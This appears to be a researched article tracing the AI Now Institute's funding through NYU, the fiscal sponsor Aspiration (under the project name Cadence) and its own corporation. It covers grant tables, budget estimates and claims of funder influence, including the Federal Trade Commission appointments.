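# How the AI Now Institute has been funded since it left New York University

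## What is AI Now, and whose tax returns record its money?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017, when Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are now its co-executive directors, and Whittaker, now president of the messaging app Signal, is its chief advisor. On its website, the institute says it opposes "unbridled commercial surveillance", the consolidation of power in very few companies and a lack of public accountability. Its staff write reports and testify before legislatures. The institute left NYU in 2022 and says it is now funded by foundation grants and takes no money from corporations.

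That account is hard to check. US charities publish yearly tax returns, but for most of its history AI Now was not a separate charity. It was part of a university and then of a San Francisco technology nonprofit called Aspiration. Their returns include its income, which appears under a different name in Aspiration's.

### Form 990 and fiscal sponsorship

The tax return is Form 990. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, an entry in its database of charity filings, notes that most tax-exempt organisations must file the form every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A charity uses it to report its total income and spending, describe its programmes, and list its officers and its best-paid staff and contractors. The public copy normally omits donors' names, so a researcher has to look for them in the funders' records. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which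 lists the recipient, purpose and amount of every grant they paid, and many also keep a public grants database.

Many projects are not legal entities, so they don't file their own tax returns. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity takes in such a project and receives its funding. The sponsor holds the money for the project, employs the staff, usually keeps a share as its fee, and files one return for itself and all the projects it houses.

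Aspiration offers its projects back-office services, including payroll, benefits, grants management, contracts and dedicated bank accounts. Its template *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* sets up a restricted fund for each project and commits Aspiration to pay out whatever comes into that fund, minus an administrative charge. AI Now's terms may have differed.

A funder's records name the sponsor as the recipient of a grant for a sponsored project. The project appears only in the grant description, if at all, so the grant can easily be mistaken for one supporting the sponsor's own work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration*, its list of grants to the charity, includes 2026 awards for two separate projects, the Citizens and Technology Exchange and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Grantable, a site that compiles grants from tax filings, lists a 2023 payment from the Omidyar Network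 Fund to Aspiration with the purpose "To support Grantee's project, AI Now".

### Three legal homes

| Period | Legal home | Whose Form 990 covers the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2022 | New York University | NYU's, inside the university's totals |
| March 2022 to 2025 | Aspiration, as fiscal sponsor | Aspiration's, under the project name Cadence |
| From June 2025 | AI Now Institute Inc | Its own |

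AI Now began as a symposium on the near-term effects of AI, which Crawford and Whittaker co-chaired in July 2016 with two offices of the Obama White House (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017, *AI Now 2017 Report*). The institute launched on 15 November 2017. The announcement from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, names six NYU schools and centres as partners, including law, business and data science, and describes a further partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union. AI Now was not a separate legal entity, so a gift to it was a gift to NYU, and NYU's tax return would include that gift in a total of billions of dollars without showing it separately.

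AI Now left NYU sometime between December 2021 and mid-2022. In December 2021, Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* still described Whittaker as a research professor at NYU. In April 2022, the Ford Foundation approved a $170,000 grant, backdated to March, which was its first for AI Now to go through Aspiration. AI Now says it became independent "as of mid-2022", a few months after the grant's start date. A research group can easily have new money in one place while its staff finish their contracts in another, so NYU may have covered some of AI Now's costs in 2022 and Aspiration others.

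It is not clear why AI Now left NYU, and its account of its own history gives no reason. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), published within months of the move, compares the technology industry's hold on AI research with the US military's earlier influence over science, and warns that critical researchers inside and outside universities are in a "treacherous position". The essay is consistent with a wish for distance from company money, but its complaint is about companies and does not explain a break with NYU in particular. AI Now's leaders had also accepted an invitation to advise the Federal Trade Commission in 2021, so their attention had already shifted towards government, but this is not a stated motive for the move either.

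### The name Cadence

Aspiration's tax return for 2022 does not list AI Now among its sponsored projects. Aspiration's description of the programme in that filing, as reproduced by the data site Intellispect, names five projects: Cabbage Tree Labs, Cadence, Collaborative Knowledge Foundation, Open Referral and Tahoe-LAFS.

The title of the Ford Foundation's 2022 grant, *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research*, joins the two names with a slash and attaches them to a single body of research, on the ethical use and regulation of AI. The phrase "Project Committee" may come from the arrangement in Aspiration's template contract, where the other party is an unincorporated nonprofit that manages the project's affairs. A committee with the project's name would fill that role. This is an inference from the template, but it accounts for wording that is otherwise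 hard to explain.

A slash can also join two separate bodies that share a grant, so Ford's title alone does not show that Cadence is AI Now. In the pay list of the same 2022 return, Aspiration reported a "Sarah West, Managing Director" among its staff, and the Ford Foundation, in a feature on its grantees, identified Sarah Myers West as managing director of the AI Now Institute. Since Aspiration employed AI Now's managing director in a year when it reported a project called Cadence but none called AI Now, it seems safe to conclude that the two are the same.

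It is less clear how old the name Cadence is. The 2022 return gives no date for Cadence's arrival at Aspiration, and the earliest dated link between Cadence and AI Now is Ford's grant from March of that year. AI Now's staff could have chosen the name for the move, or taken over an existing shell at Aspiration. Aspiration's returns for 2021 and earlier would show which. If Cadence appears in them, some of what is recorded under that name may not be AI Now's.

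### Its own corporation, and its first return

AI Now Institute Inc is the corporation that ended AI Now's dependence on a sponsor. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a commercial profile of the charity, lists it as a public charity in New York with an IRS ruling date of June 2025. The exact date is tentative, because a private company's profile is weaker evidence than the IRS's own register or its letter to the charity. The Ford Foundation's records support the profile by naming AI Now Institute Inc itself as the grantee of a general grant, approved in November 2025, for work on the technology industry's concentrated power.

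On paper, the handover from Aspiration was untidy. In November 2025, five months after the ruling, the AI Now Institute's website still described it as "fiscally sponsored by Aspiration". A year later the website instead described AI Now as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the tax code's term for a charity. Perhaps nobody had updated the page, or Aspiration may have gone on administering older grants for a while after the new corporation existed. In the second case, AI Now's income for 2025 is spread over two returns, and any balance that Aspiration passed on would appear in both, as money going out of one organisation and coming into the other. Anyone adding the two returns together would have to subtract that balance to avoid counting it twice.

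The relevant tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 are therefore Aspiration's. A search for AI Now's own returns for those years should find none, but that doesn't mean it failed to file.

AI Now's first tax return of its own is for 2025. A charity must file by the fifteenth day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends, and can get six more months on request. If AI Now uses the calendar year, its return was due on 15 May 2026, or 16 November 2026 with the extension. Collections of filed returns had none for the corporation in June 2026, which means little, since AI Now may have taken the extension and the IRS is slow to publish returns. Charities must show their returns to anyone who asks, so the quickest way to get this one is probably to write to AI Now.

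### Who paid while AI Now was at NYU

The Ford Foundation's funding is the most clearly documented. It made two grants of $250,000 each to NYU for AI Now's work. The first, *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate*, dates from October 2017, a month before the official launch, and paid for a post to guide research on AI and civil rights until August 2020. The second, *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*, ran from September 2019 to August 2021.

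The other funders are named, but hardly any amounts are available. The fullest list is in InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, an entry in a conservative research group's encyclopedia of nonprofits. It names the past funders as Microsoft Research, DeepMind, the MacArthur Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Minderoo Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The entry is careless in places, such as dating the founding to 2007, but its list of funders cites AI Now's own website as of June 2024, and AI Now had no reason to invent corporate donors. Whittaker's chair at NYU also carried Minderoo's name.

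*The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, a December 2019 essay in The Intercept by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, is a second source on AI Now's company funding. It argues that technology companies were paying for academic work on AI ethics to prevent binding regulation, and gives AI Now as an example, with a founder from Microsoft and partial funding from "Microsoft, Google, and DeepMind". The essay is a polemic and gives no figures for AI Now. AI Now's own list includes Microsoft and DeepMind but not Google. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so the essay may have counted one gift under two names.

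DeepMind probably began supporting AI Now in the institute's first months. In October 2017 the company opened an ethics unit, and the International Business Times reported that AI Now would be one of its initial partners. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit would "conduct and fund" research and praised Crawford's work in particular, but they did not mention a grant to AI Now. Besides its funding, Microsoft paid Crawford's salary as a researcher, and in March 2019 it held a workshop on disability and bias with AI Now and NYU's Center for Disability Studies, which the AI Now Institute (2019) wrote up. The workshop is evidence that they collaborated, but it does not show who paid for it.

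The largest grant reported from this period is also the least certain. Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, lists a $1.5 million grant in 2017 from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. That would be three times Ford's two grants combined. But the directory lists the grant twice, with the same amount and the same date of 1 January, ten months before the institute opened. The date is presumably a placeholder and the second entry a duplicate. The directory also still places AI Now at NYU. Luminate very likely did fund AI Now, since InfluenceWatch lists it among the institute's supporters in June 2024, but the amount needs confirmation from Luminate.

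### When the refusal of corporate money began

AI Now gives only one date for its policy, saying that "As of mid-2022" it is independent and does not accept funding from corporate donors. The natural reading is that both began then, but the statement would also be true if AI Now had stopped taking company money while it was still at NYU. The Intercept's essay describes the funding in the past tense and gives no years, so it doesn't narrow down the date. By AI Now's account, the refusal began no later than mid-2022, and there is no firm evidence that it began earlier.

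AI Now writes that it does not "currently" take corporate money, but it makes no commitment about the future. The policy also applies only to companies as donors, so AI Now can still take money from foundations whose wealth came from the technology industry, as it had before. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, one of its funders in the university years, was a $27 million fund. According to The Intercept, most of that came from Omidyar and from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who sat on Microsoft's board. Omidyar's money continued after the move, as the 2023 payment to Aspiration shows.

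## Who has funded AI Now since 2022, and how large is its budget?

Foundations have given or promised the AI Now Institute at least $5.5 million since the start of 2022, nearly half of it in 2026. From 2022 to 2025, traceable grants totaled about $670,000 to $800,000 a year. AI Now probably had rather more to spend than this, since its two directors' pay alone would have taken almost half of the traceable grants for 2024.

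The $5.5 million is the sum of grants attributed to AI Now in a funder's own records or tax return. It is a minimum, because some donors keep no public record and some grant descriptions are too vague to match to a project. AI Now's first tax return would be a better guide, but Holdings has no filing for the new corporation (EIN 33-3562042).

### Fourteen grants from seven funders

The Ford Foundation has been the steadiest funder. Its first grant through Aspiration, AI Now's fiscal sponsor, was $170,000 for the year from March 2022. The foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research* records the next grant, $575,000 for about two years. Ford approved $300,000 of that in March 2023 and added $275,000 in February 2024. *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, also from Ford, records a grant of $367,500 for the year from November 2025, this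 time to AI Now's own corporation. Ford's annual support has roughly doubled since the first grant.

Luminate, one of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisations, gave more than Ford in 2022. Luminate's *Form 990-PF* returns for 2021 and 2022 each list a payment to Aspiration for its "Cadence" (AI Now) project. The amounts appear to be $200,000 in 2021 and $556,000 in 2022, because they are the only pair of amounts on the relevant pages that adds up to $756,000, Grantable's total for Luminate's payments to Aspiration in those years.

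The 2021 payment is too early for the table below, but it helps clarify the history of the move from New York University. Luminate's wording confirms that Cadence was AI Now and shows that Aspiration was receiving money for it by the end of 2021, at least two months before Ford's first grant through Aspiration began.

Omidyar also funds AI Now through a separate organisation, the Omidyar Network, whose list of grants includes $100,000 for "AI Now, a project of Aspiration", approved in June 2023. According to Grantable, it paid another $150,000 in 2024. Open Society, the philanthropic network of the financier George Soros, gave $400,000 through the Open Society Institute in 2023 and $250,000 through the Foundation to Promote Open Society in 2024. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made two small grants to AI Now in 2024. By Grantable's count, Mozilla made 18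 grants that year worth $712,000, about 15% of which went to AI Now.

The amounts for Open Society and Mozilla, and Omidyar's 2024 amount, come second-hand from Grantable. The grant descriptions name AI Now, so the main risk is a copying error.

The MacArthur Foundation, which had funded AI Now during its university years, resumed its support in 2025 with a one-year grant of $300,000. In 2026, AI Now received two larger awards, $2 million from the MacArthur Foundation and $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund described in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

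| Year | Funder | Amount | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Luminate | $556,000 | Luminate |
| 2022 | Ford | $170,000 | Ford Foundation |
| 2023 | Open Society Institute | $400,000 | Grantable |
| 2023 | Ford | $300,000 | Ford Foundation |
| 2023 | Omidyar Network | $100,000 | Omidyar Network |
| 2024 | Ford | $275,000 | Ford Foundation |
| 2024 | Foundation to Promote Open Society | $250,000 | Grantable |
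| 2024 | Omidyar Network | $150,000 | Grantable |
| 2024 | Mozilla | $60,000 | Grantable |
| 2024 | Mozilla | $50,000 | Grantable |
| 2025 | Ford | $367,500 | Ford Foundation |
| 2025 | MacArthur | $300,000 | MacArthur Foundation |
| 2026 | MacArthur | $2,000,000 | MacArthur Foundation |
| 2026 | Humanity AI | $500,000 | Ford Foundation |

The yearly totals are $726,000 for 2022, $800,000 for 2023, $785,000 for 2024, $667,500 for 2025 and $2.5 million for 2026. MacArthur gave 42% of the overall total and Ford gave 20%. Omidyar's two organisations together gave $806,000, or 15%, more than Open Society's $650,000.

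None of these funders is a company, which is consistent with AI Now's refusal of corporate money. However, Luminate raised about $35 million in December 2022 by selling eBay and PayPal shares it had received as donations.

### Humanity AI and the jump in 2026

Both of the 2026 awards belong to Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations that plans more than $500 million of AI-related spending over five years. Its interests are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Ford Foundation lists ten founding members:

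- Doris Duke Foundation
- Ford Foundation
- Kapor Foundation
- Lumina Foundation
- MacArthur Foundation
- Mellon Foundation
- Mozilla Foundation
- Omidyar Network
- David and Lucile Packard Foundation
- Siegel Family Endowment

Four of the coalition's ten members (Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar) had already funded AI Now directly, so the coalition is only partly a new source of income.

Its members pay some of the money into a pooled fund, which announced its first $8 million of grants on 12 May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ten organisations, including AI Now, received $500,000 each, and the remaining $3 million went to a civic project led by the research institute Data & Society. Members also make "aligned" grants from their own budgets. MacArthur's $2 million grant to AI Now is one of these, part of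 $10 million that MacArthur divided among eight organisations. AI Now's share tied for the largest with those of the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics.

The $500,000 and the $2 million are therefore separate sums, although both are labeled Humanity AI. If MacArthur has paid into the pool, its actual share of AI Now's funding must be a little above 42%, but neither announcement gives the members' contributions.

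The $2.5 million may cover more than one year, so it should not be treated as AI Now's new yearly income. The MacArthur Foundation's announcement gives no term for the $2 million, and the pooled grant has no stated term either. Of the six grants on the foundation's list for Aspiration's projects, all awarded since 2024, four were for two years, one was for three, and AI Now's own in 2025 was for one. The $2 million would come to $1 million a year over two years, or about $670,000 a year over three.

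### Grants that are easy to miscount

Foundations date their grants differently. Ford's database uses the approval date, while a Form 990-PF uses the payment date. The two agree for Ford's 2023 and 2024 grants, but they can differ when a foundation pays a large award in instalments. The recipient's accounts can differ from both, because under US accounting rules a charity normally counts an unconditional grant as income in full when the funder promises it. AI Now's return for 2026 could therefore show the whole $2 million, and its income would then appear to fall sharply in 2027.

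In February 2025 Ford approved core support to Aspiration for AI Now, to run until January 2027. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research*, an entry with the same title as the 2023 grant, now lists the amount as $0. Ford does not explain why. It probably cancelled the grant when AI Now became able to receive money itself, and made the $367,500 grant in November instead. AI Now's tax exemption came through in June, between the two approvals, which fits this explanation. Adding the original amount from an older copy of the database to the November grant would overstate Ford's support.

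The Omidyar Network's list also includes $150,000 to Aspiration, approved in November 2023, with no project named. The better match for this grant is a $150,000 payment from Omidyar in 2023 for Proof News, another of Aspiration's projects, which Grantable lists. Omidyar's payment for AI Now was the same amount but came in 2024. The approval for that payment may be too recent for Omidyar's list, where the latest entry is from March 2024.

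The Catena Foundation, a Colorado grantmaker, gave Aspiration $300,000 in 2022, but not for AI Now. Catena Foundation's *Form 990-PF* shows that the money was for a "Disinformation Situation Center". Aspiration's return for that year lists only five sponsored projects, so a large gift to Aspiration could be mistaken for AI Now funding.

### What the list may be missing

According to InfluenceWatch, as of June 2024 AI Now named Open Society, Ford, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and Luminate as its supporters. These are the same five funders with identified grants from 2022 to 2024, so another foundation is unlikely to have been a major supporter in those years, unless it asked AI Now not to name it. The rows for 2025 and 2026 have not been checked this way, but anyone can compare them with the logos of current supporters on AI Now's website.

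Further grants from the known funders are more likely to be missing, especially from Open Society. Grantable lists $5.4 million in payments from Open Society's two foundations to Aspiration between 2020 and 2024, but gives purposes for only $3.15 million. The other $2.3 million consists of five payments, apparently from before 2023, including $1 million from the Open Society Institute in 2021. Some of this money could have been for AI Now, since Luminate was already paying Aspiration for AI Now in 2021. But Open Society might have been funding Aspiration's other projects, and only the foundations' own tax returns for those years can settle the question.

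It is unclear whether a few other payments to Aspiration were for AI Now. The New Venture Fund gave $370,000 over 2023 and 2024 for "civil rights, social action, advocacy", which could describe several of Aspiration's projects. In 2024 the Freedom Together Foundation gave $120,000 for a fellowship and lab on labour and AI. That subject is close to AI Now's, but the grant description does not mention the institute. Gifts from individuals would not appear in any of these records.

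### How large the budget is

Aspiration's returns set only a very loose upper limit on AI Now's budget. Aspiration's total revenue was $10.8 million in 2022, according to Intellispect, and $9.3 million in 2023 and $10.6 million in 2024, according to Siviq, another site that republishes charity filings. AI Now's identified grants equal only 7% to 9% of those totals. In 2024 Aspiration earned $2.5 million from its own services and reported 25 sponsored projects, naming eleven of them, including Cadence.

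The 2024 figures allow a tighter ceiling. Aspiration received about $8 million in contributions that year, and Grantable lists $5.2 million in grants for work that is clearly not AI Now's. That leaves about $2.7 million for AI Now and every other project whose funding is unclear. But Aspiration began the year with $2.2 million in grants that funders had promised but not yet paid, so some of the payments Grantable lists for 2024 had probably counted as income in 2023, which would make the ceiling higher.

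The best evidence that the identified grants fall short is what Aspiration paid AI Now's directors. In 2024, by Siviq's figures, Amba Kak received $193,583 in reportable pay and Sarah Myers West $176,160, both slightly more than Aspiration's own executive director. Together that is $369,743, or 47% of the year's identified grants. West also had $26,425 in other compensation, a category that covers items such as retirement contributions and health insurance, which brings the total to about $396,000. (In 2022 West's pay was only $95,094, and Kak was not on the list of best-paid staff, as one would expect if AI Now's staff moved to Aspiration partway through that year.)

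After the directors' pay, the 2024 grants would have left less than $390,000 for other staff, payroll taxes, travel, research costs and Aspiration's fee. AI Now probably spent money left over from earlier grants, such as Luminate's $556,000, or had income that does not appear in the table, although a very small organisation could have managed without either.

The directors' pay also gives a rough estimate of the whole budget. If their pay was a third of AI Now's spending in 2024, the budget was about $1.2 million, and if it was a quarter, about $1.6 million. Those fractions are guesses, but they are more plausible than a half because the institute has several other staff. On these estimates, AI Now would have spent $400,000 to $800,000 more than its identified grants for the year.

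The size of the team gives a separate check on the 2026 budget. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute's website listed 21 people. Nine have staff titles, and the rest are fellows, advisers and residents, some of whom may be part-time or have other employers. If the two directors together still cost about $400,000 and the other seven staff cost $100,000 to $150,000 each, the payroll would be between $1.1 million and $1.5 million. (Aspiration's average in 2024 was about $89,000 per employee, including people who worked only part of the year.) Fellows, rent, travel and research could bring the total to between $1.5 million and $2 million.

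The grants identified for 2026 would cover a budget of that size. They total about $1.9 million for the year, including Ford's $367,500, if MacArthur's $2 million is for two years and the Humanity AI grant is for one. If MacArthur's grant is for three years, the total is about $1.5 million. The 2026 tax return will be the first to cover a full year of the new corporation's work.

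## What did the money support, and did funders shape the work?

Most of the foundations' money paid for AI Now's general work. Only one of its publications, a report on the business models of AI companies, clearly matches a grant for a specific project. Most of the other grants named subjects AI Now was already studying, and there is no direct evidence that a funder chose its topics or changed its findings. Critics have linked Pierre Omidyar's donations to the appointment of three AI Now researchers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, but they have not shown that the money led to the appointments.

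### What the funders said the grants were for

The purposes below come from the foundations' own grant pages and announcements, and from Grantable's copies of their tax returns.

| Funder | Year | Stated purpose | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate | 2022 | The Cadence (AI Now) project | No narrower purpose |
| Ford | 2022 | Research on the ethical use and regulation of AI | Core |
| Ford | 2023–24 | Research on concentrated power in the tech industry | Core |
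| Open Society | 2023 | AI accountability, for people most at risk of bias, error or exploitation | Broad theme |
| Open Society | 2024 | Accountability in tech and AI, and workers' rights | Broad theme |
| Omidyar Network | 2023, 2024 | AI Now itself | No narrower purpose |
| Mozilla | 2024 | Research on AI business models | Project |
| Mozilla | 2024 | A policy tracker | Project |
| MacArthur | 2025 | AI Now, as it builds its work on national security and geopolitics | Flexible |
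| Ford | 2025 | Research on concentrated power in the tech industry | General |
| MacArthur | 2026 | Expanding work on national security and AI | Named subject |
| Humanity AI | 2026 | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government | Named subjects |

On its website, the AI Now Institute says that its funding "in general" supports its broad goals and is "not earmarked to specific projects". That was accurate until the end of 2025. Mozilla's two grants were the only clear exceptions, and at $110,000 they made up less than 4% of the identified grants from 2022 to 2025. (In the university years, Ford had also paid for a named staff post.)

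The statement is harder to assess for 2026. The MacArthur Foundation announced that its $2 million would "help scale" AI Now's work on national security, and the Humanity AI grant also came with a list of subjects. If AI Now must spend both awards on those subjects, about 48% of the money traced since 2022 is restricted in some way. A subject is much broader than a project, so the statement could still be literally true, but AI Now would have less freedom than the statement suggests.

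The MacArthur Foundation's terms may be looser than its announcement implies. Its entry for the 2025 grant also mentions national security but describes the award as "flexible support". AI Now's future tax returns should help clarify the terms, because the balance sheet in Form 990 separates assets with donor restrictions from those without. A large restricted balance at the end of 2026 would be only weak evidence that the money is tied to particular work, because accountants also class a grant as restricted when the donor intends it for later years.

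### Which publications match which grants

Mozilla's grant for business-models research is the easiest to match to a publication. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) examines how OpenAI went from promising safe AI to promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, while it looked for a way to make money. It describes a business model led by hype, in which the company markets AGI and sells more ordinary commercial products. AI Now published the report in December 2024, the year of Mozilla's payment, and it covers the subject the grant was for, so Mozilla very likely paid for at least part of it. A credit in the report's acknowledgements would confirm this.

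Mozilla is less likely to have suggested the subject. In March 2024, *AI Now Team Updates* announced that Brian Merchant would join as journalist in residence to study "the business model underpinning the AI boom". Grantable gives only the year of Mozilla's payment, so AI Now may have planned the research before looking for a funder, or it may have hired Merchant after the money was promised. Mozilla's other grant, for the policy tracker, has no obvious match among AI Now's publications. The tracker could have been a tool for AI Now's own staff.

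Core support is much harder to trace because it pays for a share of everything AI Now does. One example is the 2023 Landscape report, a long survey of AI policy that AI Now published that April. It argued that the concentration of economic and political power in the largest technology companies was one of the hardest problems of the time. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, the report said companies should have to demonstrate that their products do no harm, and that audits were too weak a safeguard.

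Ford had approved its grant for research on concentrated power only a month earlier, but AI Now must have started a report of that size well before March 2023. Whittaker had also made a similar argument about company power in 2021. So although Ford's previous grant was for research on "ethical use and regulation", Ford probably took the new wording from AI Now's proposal rather than asking for the new theme itself.

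In *Make It Count*, a feature on Ford's website about the foundation's grantees, Myers West mentions in one sentence that AI Now is a Ford grantee and that it published a report on computing power in 2023, but does not say that Ford paid for the report. The report found that six regulators around the world were investigating concentration in AI infrastructure or had recently finished doing so. Similarly, MacArthur Foundation's *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards*, a short notice about AI Now's 2018 report, describes the institute as "supported by MacArthur" but does not say that the foundation paid for the report.

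AI Now Institute's 2025 Landscape report, *Artificial Power*, returned to the subject of company power. Its executive summary argues that the public can't hold the AI industry accountable without confronting the power of firms like Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. One chapter, *AI's False Gods* (2025), claims that fears of existential risk have helped the industry grow, because the warnings and the sales pitches both portray AI as supremely capable. The chapter uses Merchant's history of the term AGI, so Mozilla's $60,000 probably contributed to AI Now's main report of 2025 as well. Ford's core grant ran until March of that year, so it would have covered much of the writing.

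AI Now's work on national security began before MacArthur resumed its funding in 2025. By March 2024, AI Now was collaborating with the researcher Kerry McInerney on the idea of an AI arms race between the US and China, and Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI and warfare, had joined as an adviser. It also announced a paper from October 2024 on the risks of using commercial AI in military settings, and a report from April 2025 on how weaker safety frameworks endanger national security. Both announcements list Heidy Khlaaf, who is now its chief AI scientist, as the author. MacArthur's money may well have expanded this work.

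The Humanity AI grant might also have helped with AI Now's work on data centres, but the only evidence is that the subjects and dates are compatible. In December 2025, AI Now launched a report on using policy to stop data centre expansion. Five months later, Humanity AI announced its grant for work on labour, climate and government. Since then, AI Now has advertised for a specialist in local policy and land use. In October 2026 it co-hosted the People's AI Assembly, where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, spoke about data centres.

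AI Now has published "Uber for Nursing", a report on AI technology in the healthcare industry, though none of the identified grants mentions healthcare. According to the AI Now Institute's website, Katie Wells, who leads its healthcare work, has discussed the findings in connection with workers who become independent contractors. Open Society's 2024 grant for workers' rights and Humanity AI's grant for labour could both cover such research. Unrestricted general support could too, in which case AI Now would have chosen the subject itself.

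### The team has grown from 14 to 21

In November 2025, the AI Now Institute's website listed 14 people. A year later it listed 21, ten of whom had been on the earlier page. The number of fellows, advisers and residents rose from seven to twelve, and the number of people with staff titles from seven to nine.

AI Now's new specialised roles include a data centre policy fellow, a senior fellow and an adviser on healthcare, and an adviser on geopolitics. Aya Ibrahim became senior economic and national security fellow, while Candace Moix, the previous national security fellow, is no longer listed. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Team Updates* announced Ibrahim and two other new fellows in February 2026, the same month MacArthur announced its $2 million for national security work. MacArthur's money may pay for Ibrahim's position, but AI Now already had a national security fellow, and the other two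 new fellows were for healthcare and the AI supply chain.

The February update also named the new corporation's board of directors: Suchman, the journalist Karen Hao and the law professor Veena Dubal. AI Now describes all three as longstanding advisers and supporters of the institute, and does not describe any of them as representing a foundation.

### Omidyar's money and the Federal Trade Commission

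The most serious accusation about AI Now's funding is that Omidyar filled the FTC with people from organisations that the Omidyar Network had funded. Rosiak (2024) makes it in *Civil Beat Publisher Monopolizes Federal Trade Commission*, a reprint of an article from the right-of-centre Daily Wire. Rosiak names nine such people, including Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, who had been legal director of the Open Markets Institute. Rosiak calls AI Now "perhaps most alarming" because by January 2024 all four officials on its website had become FTC advisers "while apparently continuing to work at the nonprofit". InfluenceWatch repeats the charge.

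The basic fact is correct. The FTC announced that Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West would become senior advisers on AI, as part of an informal strategy group. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) dates the announcement to 19 November 2021. But the FTC named three people from AI Now, and Rosiak does not identify the four. The January 2024 date is also misleading, because the strategy group had disbanded by April 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites an AI Now report from that month.

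It is unclear whether the advisers also worked for AI Now while advising the FTC. All three joined the FTC from NYU, and Kak became AI Now's co-executive director in September 2022. Myers West's low pay from Aspiration in 2022 is consistent with her returning to AI Now partway through the year, but the roles may still have overlapped for some months.

All the grants in the table came after the appointments, so they can't have influenced them. But this doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Omidyar had very probably supported AI Now earlier. Luminate made a payment for AI Now in 2021, and a directory of technology projects lists a much larger Luminate grant from 2017, though the amount is uncertain. There was also an indirect route for Omidyar money through the Ethics and Governance of AI fund, which supported AI Now at NYU. The Omidyar Network put $10 million into that fund, according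 to Luminate's *Why We Invested*.

Rosiak's evidence that Omidyar planned the appointments is weak. The article quotes a document from Reset, which it describes as one of Omidyar's groups. The quoted passages are about hopes for antitrust action under President Biden and support for a "constellation of organizations" in research, communications and advocacy, but they don't mention finding anyone a job.

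Khan also had ordinary reasons to hire these three. Whittaker had already advised the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and New York City on AI and related issues, and Kak had worked on the regulation of biometric technology such as facial recognition. Bloomberg Law wrote that the appointments probably meant the agency would pay more attention to that technology. Omidyar was funding critics of concentrated power in the technology industry, and Khan was looking for advisers who knew the subject, so they could easily have picked the same people without coordinating.

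A milder version of the criticism seems right. Foundations help create the pool of experts from which a sympathetic government recruits, and Omidyar's money may have helped AI Now's leaders become prominent enough for Khan to want them. AI Now itself calls the FTC's invitation "an honor" and an opportunity for impact. It also remains close to other groups in the same network. The full Landscape report (AI Now Institute, 2025) lists Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute and Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project alongside its own staff. According to Rosiak, Omidyar funds both organisations.

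Two later moves into government, which neither critic mentions, fit the dates of the Omidyar Network's funding better. In March 2024, after Omidyar had resumed its support, AI Now announced that one former fellow was joining the civil rights division of the Department of Justice and another was working at the White House science office. Nothing connects Omidyar with those jobs either.

AI Now says its general policy is not to let funders "dictate our areas of research or influence our findings and recommendations". That policy covers research, so it does not address the Daily Wire's charge, which is about government posts.

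### What would be evidence of influence

Funders can affect research groups just by choosing which ones to pay. In December 2023, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the Omidyar Network would spend $30 million to prioritise immediate AI risks over existential ones. AI Now's 2025 report is in line with that priority and strongly criticises talk about existential risk. But AI Now had concentrated on near-term effects since its first symposium in 2016, so the Omidyar Network most likely funded people who already shared its view.

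This kind of influence builds up over time, as well-funded subjects grow and others do not. One sign of it at AI Now would be if national security took up a much larger share of its staff and publications by 2028, while subjects without a dedicated grant shrank. Even then, it would be hard to know what AI Now would have done with unrestricted money.

Stronger evidence would be a grant agreement that let a funder review drafts, or a reversal of AI Now's position soon after a new grant. For the FTC appointments, it would be a message from someone at an Omidyar organisation recommending the three advisers to Khan. Rosiak and InfluenceWatch cite no such evidence. Anyone can request the FTC's 2021 correspondence under the Freedom of Information Act, although the agency may withhold parts of it.

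There is just as little evidence of independence. ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network, Kapor and SF foundations commit $25 million* notes that Omidyar and Ford have both bought small stakes in the AI company Anthropic. AI Now criticises Anthropic in public. In April 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, Khlaaf objected that the company's limited release of its Mythos model prevented independent experts from evaluating its claims. But a small investment gives a foundation little reason to interfere with a comment like that. A report by AI Now on its funders' technology investments would be a much better test of its independence.

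## How does its funding compare with that of safety-focused groups?

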